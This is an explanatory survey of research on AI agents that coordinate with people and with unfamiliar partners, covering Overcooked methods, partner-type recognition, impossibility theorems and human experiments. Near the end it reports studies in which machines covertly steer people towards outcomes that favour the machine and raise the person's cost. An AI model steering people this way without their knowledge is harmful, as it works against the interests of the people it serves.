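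In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −3. An agent that always defects has a competitive score of 1, because −1 is the best it can get with a partner who always defects. Its cooperative score is only about 0.03, because its copies and tit-for-tat players soon defect too, so its adaptability is also about 0.03. An agent that always cooperates has a perfect cooperative score but a competitive score of 0, so its adaptability is 0.

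Pedersen and Crandall compared two ways of training the network in three games: this prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt on a grid with three hunters, and a ten-player game about popularity. Under epsilon-greedy training, the network explored in at most 10 per cent of its choices. Under the alternative, REGAETune, it first chose entirely at random and learned from the results. It then went through the training conditions again, choosing the options it now rated highest, and learned from those results.

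Average adaptability was 0.418 with REGAETune and 0.188 with epsilon-greedy training. In the stag hunt, 41 of the 90 networks trained epsilon-greedily always hunted the hare and the other 49 always hunted the stag, whatever their partners did. Their average competitive and cooperative scores were both moderate, even though each network was good with only one type of partner. This resembles the defection trap in the brick game.

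The neural network did not improve on AlegAATr, which scored 0.413 with the same two-stage training. Neither scored well in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best network reached 0.517 and AlegAATr 0.399. By the paper's formula, an agent that played tit-for-tat would score about 0.97 in the same test, since it loses only the first round to a constant defector and cooperates fully with its copies. The agents had a similar strategy in their set, so the difficulty was learning to choose it.

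Seven people who played the stag hunt had an adaptability of only 0.049, mostly because they kept chasing the stag when their partners would not help. But they had no training and may have found it hard to picture a grid whose opposite edges connect. The main tests used artificial partners with no way to talk, so it is still unknown whether better training would make up for the lack of speech with a human partner.

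## Training with many partners and recognising the one at hand

Crandall and colleagues designed S# mainly for games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Common-reward tasks have no such conflict, and the difficulty is coordination. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in Overcooked, where it matters which way a person tends to walk round the kitchen, which jobs they take on and how well they do them. The two main remedies are to train an agent with so many partners that a new one rarely behaves in an unfamiliar way, and to have the agent identify during play what kind of partner it has met.

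### Why self-play fails with people

Self-play has worked very well in competitive games such as Go. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works less well in cooperative ones. In a competitive game, a copy of the agent that finds a weakness in its opponent forces the opponent to change, so training keeps producing new situations. In a cooperative game, two copies that have found a good way to work together have no reason to look for another, because neither can improve the score by changing its behaviour alone.

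The copies therefore settle on private conventions. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents that meet face to face and have to pass each other. There are two ways to do this that both work, but copies that always use one never learn what to do when a partner prefers the other.

Jha and colleagues built a small game to show how agents trained by self-play can fail with new partners. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares, and each has to stand on a different green square. The pair loses a point on every step and earns 3 on every step with both squares occupied. An ideal pair needs three steps to get into position and then gains a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for a total of 191. One trained pair may always send red up and blue down, while another does the reverse.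 If the red agent from the first pair then plays with the blue agent from the second, both go up, and they lose a point on every step until one gives way. In the experiment, self-play agents coordinated poorly with separately trained partners even on the grid where they had trained.

Training a group of agents with one another does not solve this. Strouse and colleagues point out that the agents end up playing in much the same way because their shared score encourages it.

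### Populations of partners

Strouse and colleagues instead trained the partners separately. In the first stage of their method, fictitious co-play, they trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points so that the agents would develop different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. In the second stage, they trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

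Including less skilled partners in training made a large difference. When the fictitious co-play agent worked with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game. An agent trained only with the 32 finished experts averaged 4.7 with the proxy. With an untrained partner, the two agents averaged 8.6 and 1.0. Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with the agents. The fictitious co-play agent scored significantly higher than agents trained through self-play, in a group, or with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it to all three.

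Later methods tried to cover more of the ways a partner might behave. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) rewarded training partners for increasing the population's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, which trains a generative model on games played by such populations and uses it to invent new partners that resemble the originals without copying them. When paired with a human proxy, agents trained on these invented partners scored higher than agents trained directly on the original populations. The gain was largest in the two kitchens that allowed the most ways of cooperating.

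### New kitchens as well as new partners

These methods train an agent for one kitchen at a time. Jha and colleagues found that a fictitious co-play agent could adapt to either convention in the game with the green squares but failed when the squares or starting positions changed. They therefore kept self-play and varied the surroundings instead of the partners. If the squares move every game, a rule like "red goes up" stops working, and the agent has to learn something more general. On a grid it had never seen, with separately trained partners, their agent reached 0.931 of the theoretical maximum, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player.

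Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 different solvable Overcooked kitchens. In a test with people, their agents outscored population-trained ones, and participants rated them above those from every other method.

But varying the surroundings does not remove every convention. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a foraging task where both players must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play and fictitious co-play agents failed when the goals moved. Agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal positions, but their scores fell with new partners. A rule such as "go to the goal further left" would explain this, because it works wherever the goals are but fails with a partner who goes right.

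Zhang and colleagues' own method, cross-environment co-play, varies both the partner and the environment. They first trained partners by self-play across generated kitchens and built a population from six of them, each saved at an early, middle and late stage of training. They then trained a new agent with a partner from this population in a generated kitchen every game. In the foraging task, when both the partner and the goals were new, this agent scored about twice as much as one trained by Jha and colleagues' method.

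Jha and colleagues had also tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, but without good results. Zhang and colleagues added next-state prediction. At every step, the agent's network has to predict the kitchen's next state from its summary of the game so far and the agent's own next action. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, for example, the network has to predict whether the partner will drop it in to get the pot's contents right. The agent chooses its actions from the same summary, so what the network has learned about the partner can influence them. Without this prediction task, the agents scored clearly lower with separately trained partners.

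### Cross-environment co-play with people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online and assigned each to one of two kitchens. Both kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, have a loop of floor around a central counter, so two cooks walking in opposite directions block each other. Every participant played one game of 200 steps with each of six agents in random order:

| Training method | What varies in training | Had it trained in the test kitchen? |
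|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | partners' conventions and skill | yes |
| Maximum entropy population | partners, with a bonus for variety | yes |
| CoMeDi | partners, with pressure towards different conventions | yes |
| PACE | partners, with a reward for identifying them | yes |
| Jha and colleagues' method | kitchens | no |
| Cross-environment co-play | partners and kitchens | no |

Teams with the cross-environment co-play agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The result is stronger because four of the five other agents had trained in the kitchen used for the test.

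The kitchens were only partly new, however. Jha and colleagues' generator, which Zhang and colleagues also used, keeps the walls of the five standard Overcooked kitchens and moves the pots, ingredients and serving points. The floor plans were therefore familiar to the agent, and the task was still to make soup. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests without people in 100 more generated kitchens, where the four single-kitchen methods failed and cross-environment co-play still did better than Jha and colleagues' method.

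The advantage probably came more from the range of kitchens and the prediction task than from variety among the partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each population acted in the same situation, on a scale where zero means they all act alike. Their own population scored 0.30, about the same as fictitious co-play at 0.31 and below CoMeDi at 0.43.

The agent also learned to recognise some differences between partners without being explicitly trained to. Zhang and colleagues could use its internal summary to predict, better than chance, whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and accuracy improved as the game went on. When they applied the same test to games with people, the players classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked.

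The agent acted differently depending on the partner it recognised. In one situation in Coordination Ring, a pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent puts its onion in the nearer pot, since such a partner reliably brings the next one. With a beginner, it tends to put the onion in the other pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. Zhang and colleagues caution that the summary captures a partner's general skill better than their specific intentions.

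### Choosing a skill to suit the partner

Other researchers give the agent a small set of skills and train it to choose among them according to the partner's behaviour. One part of the agent observes the game and selects a skill, and another carries out the moves. The skills are hard to keep distinct. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) explain in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* that if only finished dishes earn a reward, all the skills tend to converge on one dominant behaviour, so they add a reward for acting differently under different skills.

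*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), by the same team, describes a related method. It rewards the agent when each skill leads to similar situations with different partners, and when different skills lead to different situations. The agent learned five or six skills, depending on the kitchen. In a test with 19 people, teams scored 30 to 75 per cent more with this agent than with an older skill-based one. But the older agent was the only one people played with for comparison, so the study does not show whether having several skills is better than having a single flexible policy.

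### How TALENTS identifies a partner

TALENTS makes the identification explicit. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, built it for a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire. For the version that played with people, they began with 24 artificial players that had different tastes. One might gain 20 extra points for washing a plate, for example, and lose 30 for delivering a dish. The method then has five steps:

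1. Each of these players plays with a partner trained to suit it, and the researchers record the games.
2. A neural network compresses 50 steps of a player's behaviour into eight numbers. A second network uses those numbers and the current scene to predict the player's next 50 actions. Players with similar habits end up with similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the results into types. In one kitchen it found 11.
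4. The agent trains with simulated partners of each type, which the second network generates. The agent receives the partner's type as an input and learns how to respond to it.
5. In a real game, nobody gives the agent the type. Every type predicts the person's next action, and the agent responds to the type that has been predicting best.

The last step uses the fixed-share rule. The agent keeps a weight for each type, and the weights add up to 1. After each action by the person, it updates them in two stages:

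interim weight = old weight × (probability the type gave to the action)^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

new weight = (1 − α) × interim weight + α / K

K is the number of types. The learning rate η controls how much each action counts, and α is the share of the total weight that the rule spreads equally over all types after every action. Li and colleagues set η to 0.2 and α to 0.4.

Suppose there are three types, a chopper, a washer and a server, each with a starting weight of 1/3. The person acts like a chopper, taking an action with probability 0.8 under the chopper type and 0.4 under each of the others. The chopper's weight becomes 1/3 × 0.8^0.2 = 0.319 and the others become 1/3 × 0.4^0.2 = 0.278. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.365 for the chopper and 0.318 for each of the others. Sharing 40% of the total weight equally among the three types then gives the chopper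 0.6 × 0.365 + 0.4/3 = 0.352 and the others 0.324 each.

In the table, the person acts like a chopper three times and then switches to washing. The probabilities stay at 0.8 for the type that fits and 0.4 for the others. The last column leaves out the sharing stage.

| Action | Person acts as | With sharing: chopper / washer / server | Without sharing: chopper / washer / server |
|---|---|---|---|
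| 1 | chopper | 0.352 / 0.324 / 0.324 | 0.365 / 0.318 / 0.318 |
| 2 | chopper | 0.364 / 0.318 / 0.318 | 0.398 / 0.301 / 0.301 |
| 3 | chopper | 0.371 / 0.314 / 0.314 | 0.431 / 0.284 / 0.284 |
| 4 | washer | 0.346 / 0.340 / 0.314 | 0.414 / 0.313 / 0.273 |
| 5 | washer | 0.331 / 0.357 / 0.312 | 0.395 / 0.344 / 0.261 |
| 6 | washer | 0.322 / 0.367 / 0.311 | 0.376 / 0.376 / 0.248 |

With sharing, the washer's weight overtakes the chopper's at the second action after the switch, whereas without it the two weights are only equal after three actions. The difference grows the longer the partner chops before switching. Without sharing, it would take 1,200 actions as a washer to cancel out 1,200 as a chopper. With sharing, two actions are always enough in this example, because the chopper's weight never rises above about 0.38.

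The same property makes the agent easy to mislead. It responds fully to whichever type it rates most likely, even by a small margin, so it would mistake a chopper who washes two plates in a row for a washer. A smaller α would make the agent steadier but slower to detect a real change.

Li and colleagues tested the rule by replacing an artificial partner with a different one halfway through a game of 2,400 steps. A version without sharing earned less in the second half because it failed to update its estimate. An earlier account of the work, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, describes this version's bias towards the first partner as irrecoverable. The arithmetic above suggests why, since equally strong evidence for the second partner would take the whole second half to cancel the evidence from the first half.

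Fixed share also has a mathematical guarantee that, if α suits how often the partner switches, the agent's predictions over a long game will be nearly as good on average as if it had known the best type for each stretch. Li and colleagues take this to mean that with a new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest type it knows. But the rule's losses measure how well it predicts the partner's actions, not how many dishes the team delivers. The type that best predicts a person's next move may not be the one whose response helps them most.

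### TALENTS with artificial partners and people

Li and colleagues compared TALENTS with GAMMA and with a generalist trained directly on the same population. The table shows each method's average score with 12 artificial partners that none of the agents had played with before, when all three methods started from the population with different tastes.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
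| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS was far ahead in the first two kitchens and about level with the generalist in Ring. The generalist did best in Forced Coordination, where counters separate the players and each can reach only some of the equipment. Li and colleagues suggest that TALENTS and GAMMA spent much of their training in this kitchen with ineffective partners, and so received too little reward to learn the task well. Their training procedure made this worse by more often selecting the partners with whom the agent scored lowest.

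In the study with people, 119 participants each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, one game with each agent. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent (p = .003 for the overall difference). Participants also rated TALENTS above the generalist for trust and how smoothly the team worked, but its advantage over GAMMA on these ratings was not significant. Li and colleagues excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging by the reported statistics, about 85 participants remained in the analysis of scores and just over 60 in the analysis of ratings.

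The training used no human data, yet the types learned from artificial players were useful with people. The study does not show how closely individual participants fitted a type, or whether the agent did worse with those who fitted none. Li and colleagues slowed the agents to human speed, which they think may have hindered the agents' long-term planning.

### When the partner is out of sight

The agents described so far can all see the whole kitchen. A robot in a real building often cannot see its partner, which makes the partner harder to recognise. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) adapted the kitchens from the TALENTS study so that each player saw only the seven-by-seven area around them.

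Their agent, PIP, deals with the restricted view in two ways. Partners who behave differently can look alike when much of their behaviour is hidden, so a model trained on one player's view may generate partners that are too similar. Yang and colleagues first trained a model on everything that either player could see, then trained a second model to match the first model's descriptions of partners using one player's view alone. The second model generates PIP's training partners.

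PIP also estimates its partner's current location and predicts their location up to 20 steps ahead, their next few actions, and their longer-term tendencies. In training, it learns to do this from the true positions and actions, which the simulator supplies. During play, it has only its own observations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data could be hard to obtain outside a simulator.

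Sixty-six people played a two-minute game with each of three agents, PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, without knowing which was which. GOAT uses a partner model like GAMMA's but searches for partners that its agent plays badly with.

| Agent | Mean reward | Participants who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 |

PIP's advantage was statistically significant for both reward and ranking. Tests with artificial partners in the Open kitchen indicate that it came from both better training partners and the estimates. GAMMA scored 163 there. Better training partners alone raised this to 182, the estimates alone to 183, and the two together to 249. When Yang and colleagues blanked out the estimates during play, PIP's performance fell most with the partners who were most often out of sight.

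Predicting the partner's behaviour helped only in some designs. When Yang and colleagues added simpler predictions of the partner's location and action to GAMMA's network, GAMMA's score fell from 163 to 89. PIP keeps its estimates in a separate memory so that learning to predict does not interfere directly with learning to act. Zhang and colleagues' agent uses one summary for both predicting and acting and still benefited from prediction, so keeping the two separate isn't always necessary.

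In the Forced Coordination layout, PIP averaged 25.4 with artificial partners and the next best agent averaged 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error. TALENTS also had its only losses in this layout. Identifying the partner's preferences may add little when the layout determines most of each player's job.

Yang and colleagues also tested PIP in a mining game that resembles the stag hunt. A player can mine iron alone for 1 point, or both players can earn 8 points each by mining the same piece of gold within three steps of each other. PIP averaged 213.5, GAMMA 171.3 and GOAT 153.1 when paired with three fixed programs, one that cooperated, one that defected and one that did some of each. The paper gives only the average over the three programs, so it is unclear whether PIP learned to stop waiting at the gold when its partner was not coming.

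### Generalists and recognisers

A generalist can be useful from the start because it does not have to identify its partner, but behaviour that is acceptable to everyone may suit nobody well. A recogniser can fit its behaviour closely to the person, but it needs time to identify their type and may choose badly if they match none of its existing types.

Whether a generalist or a recogniser does better depends on how long the game lasts and how many people fit no known type. Suppose, as an invented example, that a generalist delivers 7 dishes a minute with any familiar type of partner. A recogniser delivers 6 in its first minute, while it is still guessing, and 10 a minute after that. The generalist delivers more in a one-minute game (7 dishes to 6), but the recogniser delivers more in a four-minute game (36 to 28). Now suppose that with people who fit no known type, the generalist delivers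 5 dishes a minute and the recogniser only 3. Over four minutes with these people, the generalist delivers 20 dishes and the recogniser 12. In four-minute games, the recogniser is therefore better on average only if such people make up less than half of those it meets.

In the studies with people, Zhang and colleagues' games lasted 200 steps and Li and colleagues' lasted 2,400. Li and colleagues chose long games partly to compare how well the agents adapted within a game. The two results are therefore compatible, and each method may have performed better under conditions that suited it.

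Neither group tested its agent against the other's, so either could reasonably say that its strongest opponent was missing. The recogniser that Zhang and colleagues beat was PACE, which Li and colleagues found too slow to identify a partner within one game. In Li and colleagues' tests with artificial partners, PACE averaged 313 and TALENTS averaged 606. The generalist that Li and colleagues beat had trained in a single kitchen and had no next-state prediction.

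The best evidence that recognising types helps comes from a test in which Li and colleagues varied the number of types in the Open kitchen. With only one type, TALENTS has no types to distinguish, so it becomes a generalist. It scored 651 that way, compared with 866 with the 11 types that the clustering method had recommended, 620 with four types and 649 with 16. Recognising types therefore improved on the generalist only when the types divided partners up well.

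People who fit no type are harder to handle. Li and colleagues say that TALENTS can handle new partners only if they behave much like those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit for their generalist, whose performance depends on the variety of its training partners and kitchens. A recogniser has the advantage that it can detect an unfamiliar person when every type keeps giving low probabilities to what that person does. TALENTS does not use this signal. It rescales the types' weights after every action, so the least bad type still gets the most weight and the agent responds as if the person were of that type. A designer could combine the two approaches by having the agent fall back on a generalist policy whenever all the predictions are poor.

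Current evidence favours Zhang and colleagues' method for a robot that moves between rooms or buildings. Li and colleagues trained TALENTS on a fixed set of kitchens, and Yang and colleagues trained PIP separately for every layout, so neither study shows that recognition carries over to a new layout. TALENTS looks more attractive for a robot that stays in one workplace and works with the same few people for hours, because the time it takes to identify them matters much less.

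Neither approach accounts for the agent's influence on its partner's habits. The training partners in cross-environment co-play never change. TALENTS can follow a person who switches from chopping to washing, but it does not model the possibility that its own behaviour may have caused the switch. It therefore cannot steer a partner towards a better way of working, and the earlier account of TALENTS lists such steering as a task for future research.

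## When the person is learning too

People change their behavior as they get used to an agent. The fixed-share rule can follow such changes, but when the agent causes them, each of its actions alters the behavior it is trying to learn. Theorists have asked whether any algorithm is guaranteed to learn to cooperate with such partners, and experimenters have measured how people respond to machines that adapt to them.

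### Two partners that no strategy can satisfy

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, start with a small game. To make it concrete, suppose that a robot and a worker carry tables through one of two doors, and that the worker can also choose to work alone. The robot's payoffs are:

| | Worker goes left | Worker goes right | Worker works alone |
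|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot goes right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Anna goes left until the robot first goes right, and then she works alone for good. Ben goes right until the robot first goes left, and then he also works alone for good. Both are grim trigger players, and a robot that knows which of them it has met can work with either easily. It earns 2 a round by always going left with Anna or always going right with Ben.

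No strategy earns 2 with both. The robot learns which worker it has met from the worker's first move, but by then its own first move has permanently ended cooperation with one of them. The best it can do is toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. It then averages 2 half the time and 1 half the time, for an expected payoff of 3/2 with either worker. Even a robot patient enough to easily meet the discount-factor condition for cooperation faces this problem.

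Loftin and Oliehoek measure the loss by adaptive regret, which is the average payoff that the best strategy in a given set would have earned with this partner from the beginning, minus what the learner earned. Here it is 2 − 3/2 = 1/2. Adaptive regret is a long-run version of Arora and colleagues' policy regret.

People can use a strategy similar to grim trigger with machines. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) points out that a person may respond to an agent's early mistakes by disengaging it permanently.

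### Why forgiveness is not enough

Loftin and Oliehoek next consider partners who forgive every mistake. Suppose a worker counts how often the robot has used each door and goes through the one it has used more. If the robot has gone left 10 times, it has to go right 11 times before the worker follows, and after 1,000 times left it has to go right 1,001 times. The worker always switches eventually, but how long that takes depends on how often the robot has gone left.

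A partner is *flexible* if repeating an action for some fixed number of rounds always gives the learner a good estimate of its long-run value, whatever has happened before. Known algorithms can bring adaptive regret down to zero with flexible partners by giving each strategy a long enough trial. The worker who counts is *open-ended* but not flexible. With an open-ended partner, each fixed action's long-run value is the same after any history, but there is no limit on how long that value takes to appear.

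No algorithm can succeed with every open-ended partner. The proof uses a game with N actions in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. It constructs a partner to suit the learner's habits:

- Some learners eventually settle on one action. The partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner matches only one action, the one on which the learner was least likely to settle. With ten actions, the learner has at most about a 1 in 10 chance of having chosen it. Otherwise it earns 0.1 a round for ever, when it could have earned 1.
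- Other learners never stop exploring. The partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current action, chooses at random for that long, and starts matching only if the learner stays longer. The learner nearly always leaves too soon. If it stays longer next time, the partner waits longer too.

A learner might also settle in some games and explore for ever in others. Combining the two constructions covers this case and gives the theorem. For any learning algorithm and any N of at least 3, some open-ended partner causes an adaptive regret of at least

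½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The theorem is about the worst possible partner, not a typical person. The partner knows the algorithm in advance and uses a strategy built to defeat it, and a different algorithm might do well with the same partner. The result also concerns averages over infinitely many rounds, so it does not predict what will happen in 20 rounds. If the learner is not guaranteed to settle, the partner's strategy may be one that no computer program can carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some algorithm could succeed with every partner that a program can imitate. The bound gives no information when there are only two actions, as in the brick game, although Anna and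 Ben show that a learner with two actions can still fail.

The theorem does rule out a guarantee that makes no assumptions about people. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. If Anna were certain that the robot would always go left, she would have no reason for her threat, because going left would earn her as much. Loftin and Oliehoek leave the design of algorithms that use this assumption to future work.

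### Learning from people who already cooperate

Two years later, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considered only partners from a population whose members already cooperate well with each other. The paper calls a population socially intelligent if its members are consistent and compatible. A member is *consistent* if it earns nearly as much as it would have by repeating any single action against the moves its partner actually made. Members are *compatible* if any two of them do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and it is efficient if no other equilibrium is better for both.

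The agent first studies records of members playing each other. It then plays in two stages, a method that Loftin and colleagues call imitate-then-commit:

1. In the opening rounds, it copies what a member of the population would do. This reveals what the partner wants and brings the pair to a good pattern of play.
2. It then commits to a fixed mix of actions, chosen so that the partner's best reply pays the partner almost as much as the opening pattern did. A consistent partner will find that reply or something equally good.

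Copying a member for a whole game could take an impossible amount of data, because the right move may depend on everything that has happened so far. If each player has two actions, a round has four possible outcomes, so 100 rounds have about 10^60 possible histories, while five rounds have only 1,024. An agent that only has to imitate a short opening therefore needs far fewer observations.

Loftin and colleagues judge the agent by its altruistic regret, which is how much less the *partner* earns than in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. An agent cannot score well on this measure by exploiting people.

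The method still requires records of the right population, including what each recorded player wanted. Without them, nothing can guarantee cooperation between an agent and a new partner. For example, members of the population might recognise each other by an arbitrary sequence of opening moves, and they would not recognise an agent that had never seen it.

People are also unlikely to be consistent in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a tit-for-tat player facing a steady cooperator earns 40 a round, but would have earned 50 by defecting against the same moves. This makes the player inconsistent by this definition, even though cooperation is worthwhile because people play this way. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so the theory requires no more than that from a consistent pair. The guarantee is more useful in stag hunts and common-reward tasks,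 where cooperating is an equilibrium.

### How people respond to a machine that adapts

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested real people in three online experiments, each with 20 new participants. A participant moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number m that the machine chose and the participant could not see. The machine also had a cost to reduce:

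person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

These costs are lowest at different points, so the players' interests partly conflict. The table shows each player's ideal and the outcomes game theory predicts for different ways of adapting. The costs follow from the formulas.

| Outcome | h, m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium: each replies best to the other's current choice | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
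| Stackelberg equilibrium: the person leads and the machine follows | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures: each correctly predicts how the other reacts | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1, 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

The first experiment varied only the machine's speed. Each person played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven speeds. At the slowest, the machine stayed at −0.2, and people settled near −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, the machine copied the cursor instantly, so m always equalled h and the person's cost became 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096. This is lowest at h = 0.2, and people moved there. Faster adaptation nearly halved the person's cost without raising the machine's.

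In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reacted to it. It set m by a simple rule based on h, changed the rule slightly between two 20-second trials, and measured how far the person moved in response. It then switched to the best rule for someone who reacts that way. After ten such pairs of trials, play had shifted towards the consistent-conjectures outcome. The shift was significant in the players' rules but not in their positions. It helped the person and hurt the machine, so modelling a partner's reactions does not always benefit the modeller.

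The machine in the third experiment searched for the rule that minimized its cost. It set m = L × h, compared two values of L in each pair of trials, and moved L towards the better one. By the end, its cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible.

Near h = 0, each unit the person moves right directly adds 2/15 to their cost, but it also raises m by L units, which lowers their cost by 22L/75. When L is 5/11, the two effects cancel and the person has no reason to leave 0, the machine's target. People still chose their best available position, but their predicted cost rose from 0.080 to 0.096. The machine produced this result without knowing their cost function.

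The results closely matched theory, but the task was unusually simple. People saw one bar, knew nothing about what the machine was doing, and were paid a fixed $2. A person who realised that a machine was steering them might resist or retaliate, as people do in social dilemmas.

### A learner that finds the person's optimum

A machine can also use people's reactions for their benefit. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) built a learner designed to minimize a person's cost function without observing it. They had in mind devices such as exoskeletons, which should save the wearer energy but cannot easily measure the savings.

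In their game, the person's cost is h²/2 + m²/2, so the ideal is for both players to be at 0. Suppose the machine correctly believes that the person's ideal position is 0 but thinks that its own should be 0.6. It runs two trials:

1. It stays at 0.6. The person goes to 0, which confirms the first estimate.
2. It starts from 0.6 and moves one unit for every unit the person moves. The person goes to −0.3, a slightly worse position for them, because this pulls the machine down to 0.3.

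The machine updates its estimate of where it should be to 0.3. The next pair of trials lowers the estimate to 0.15, and it keeps halving. The person guides the machine simply by trying to reduce their own cost.

Isa and colleagues tested 80 people in the version where the person and the machine each controlled one number, with ten people starting from each of eight points. Another 60 played versions in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. The estimates converged on the optimum within ten iterations in all four versions. The main limitation, which Isa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experimenters chose the cost and displayed it on the screen. Outside the laboratory, people may not know exactly what they want or may change their minds.

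The usual alternative is to estimate the person's cost function directly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports an experiment in which a robot assisted the wrist movements of 20 people. The estimates for a representative participant settled in about 20 seconds.

### Agents that steer their partners

Some researchers want agents to influence people deliberately, because a person who adapts can make the teamwork better or worse. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, note that people are harder to influence than simulated agents. People respond to the same behaviour in different ways, and one person's responses change over time.

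*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) developed the method further as RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent). The robot observes only its own positions, actions and rewards. One neural network summarises each interaction as a strategy, such as which block the person picked. Another uses the last few strategies to infer the rule by which the person changes them, such as "pick whatever the robot picked last time". The robot uses both to predict the person's next strategy. It is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term reward, so it learns to act in ways that lead the person towards strategies that earn it more reward later.

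Twenty-two people played tag with a virtual robot. Each person hid somewhere on a circle, and the robot tried to reach the hidden position. It started with no experience and received no signal when a new person took over. Over 15,000 rounds, the robot caught people 37 per cent more often with RILI than with LILI, an earlier method that assumes everyone reacts in the same way. The robot always started in the upper half of the circle, so people who hid there were easier to reach. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI.

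Parekh and Losey also had 11 people choose blocks for a tower alongside a robot arm, with only 30 interactions each. The robot had already practised for 10,000 interactions with simulated people who copied it, avoided its choices or ignored it. Parekh and Losey report that RILI again earned higher rewards than LILI. The practice probably mattered a lot, because in a simulation with unfamiliar types of partner, RILI took about 1,000 interactions to recover, which is more than most people would put up with.

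The method has a mathematical guarantee, which avoids the impossibility theorem by assuming that new partners come from the same distribution as earlier ones. The guarantee is loose when there are few partners. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, the standard formula that Parekh and Losey adapt adds a margin of at least 0.49 after 10 partners and 0.26 after 40, at 95 per cent confidence.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, apply the idea to teams in Overcooked. Their method, influence-based team steering, has three stages:

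1. They train a varied pool of simulated teams and reward each agent for prompting useful actions by its teammates. If putting an onion on the counter raises the predicted chance of a useful follow-up from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent gains 0.4 for that teammate, averaged over all its teammates.
2. A neural network learns to recognise which team in the pool the current play resembles.
3. They train a new agent and reward it when play starts to look more like that of the better teams. Suppose one team has a quality score of 0.9 and another 0.4. If the resemblance shifts from 30 and 70 per cent to 60 and 40 per cent, the weighted quality rises from 0.55 to 0.70, and the agent gets a bonus based on the difference of 0.15.

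Thirty people took part in the test. Ten each played with one machine partner, and the other 20 played in pairs with a machine as the third teammate. They played in three kitchens with three different machine partners: the steering agent, GAMMA and an agent from maximum entropy training. Players were not allowed to talk.

| Team and kitchen | Steering agent | Maximum entropy | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
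| One person, Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

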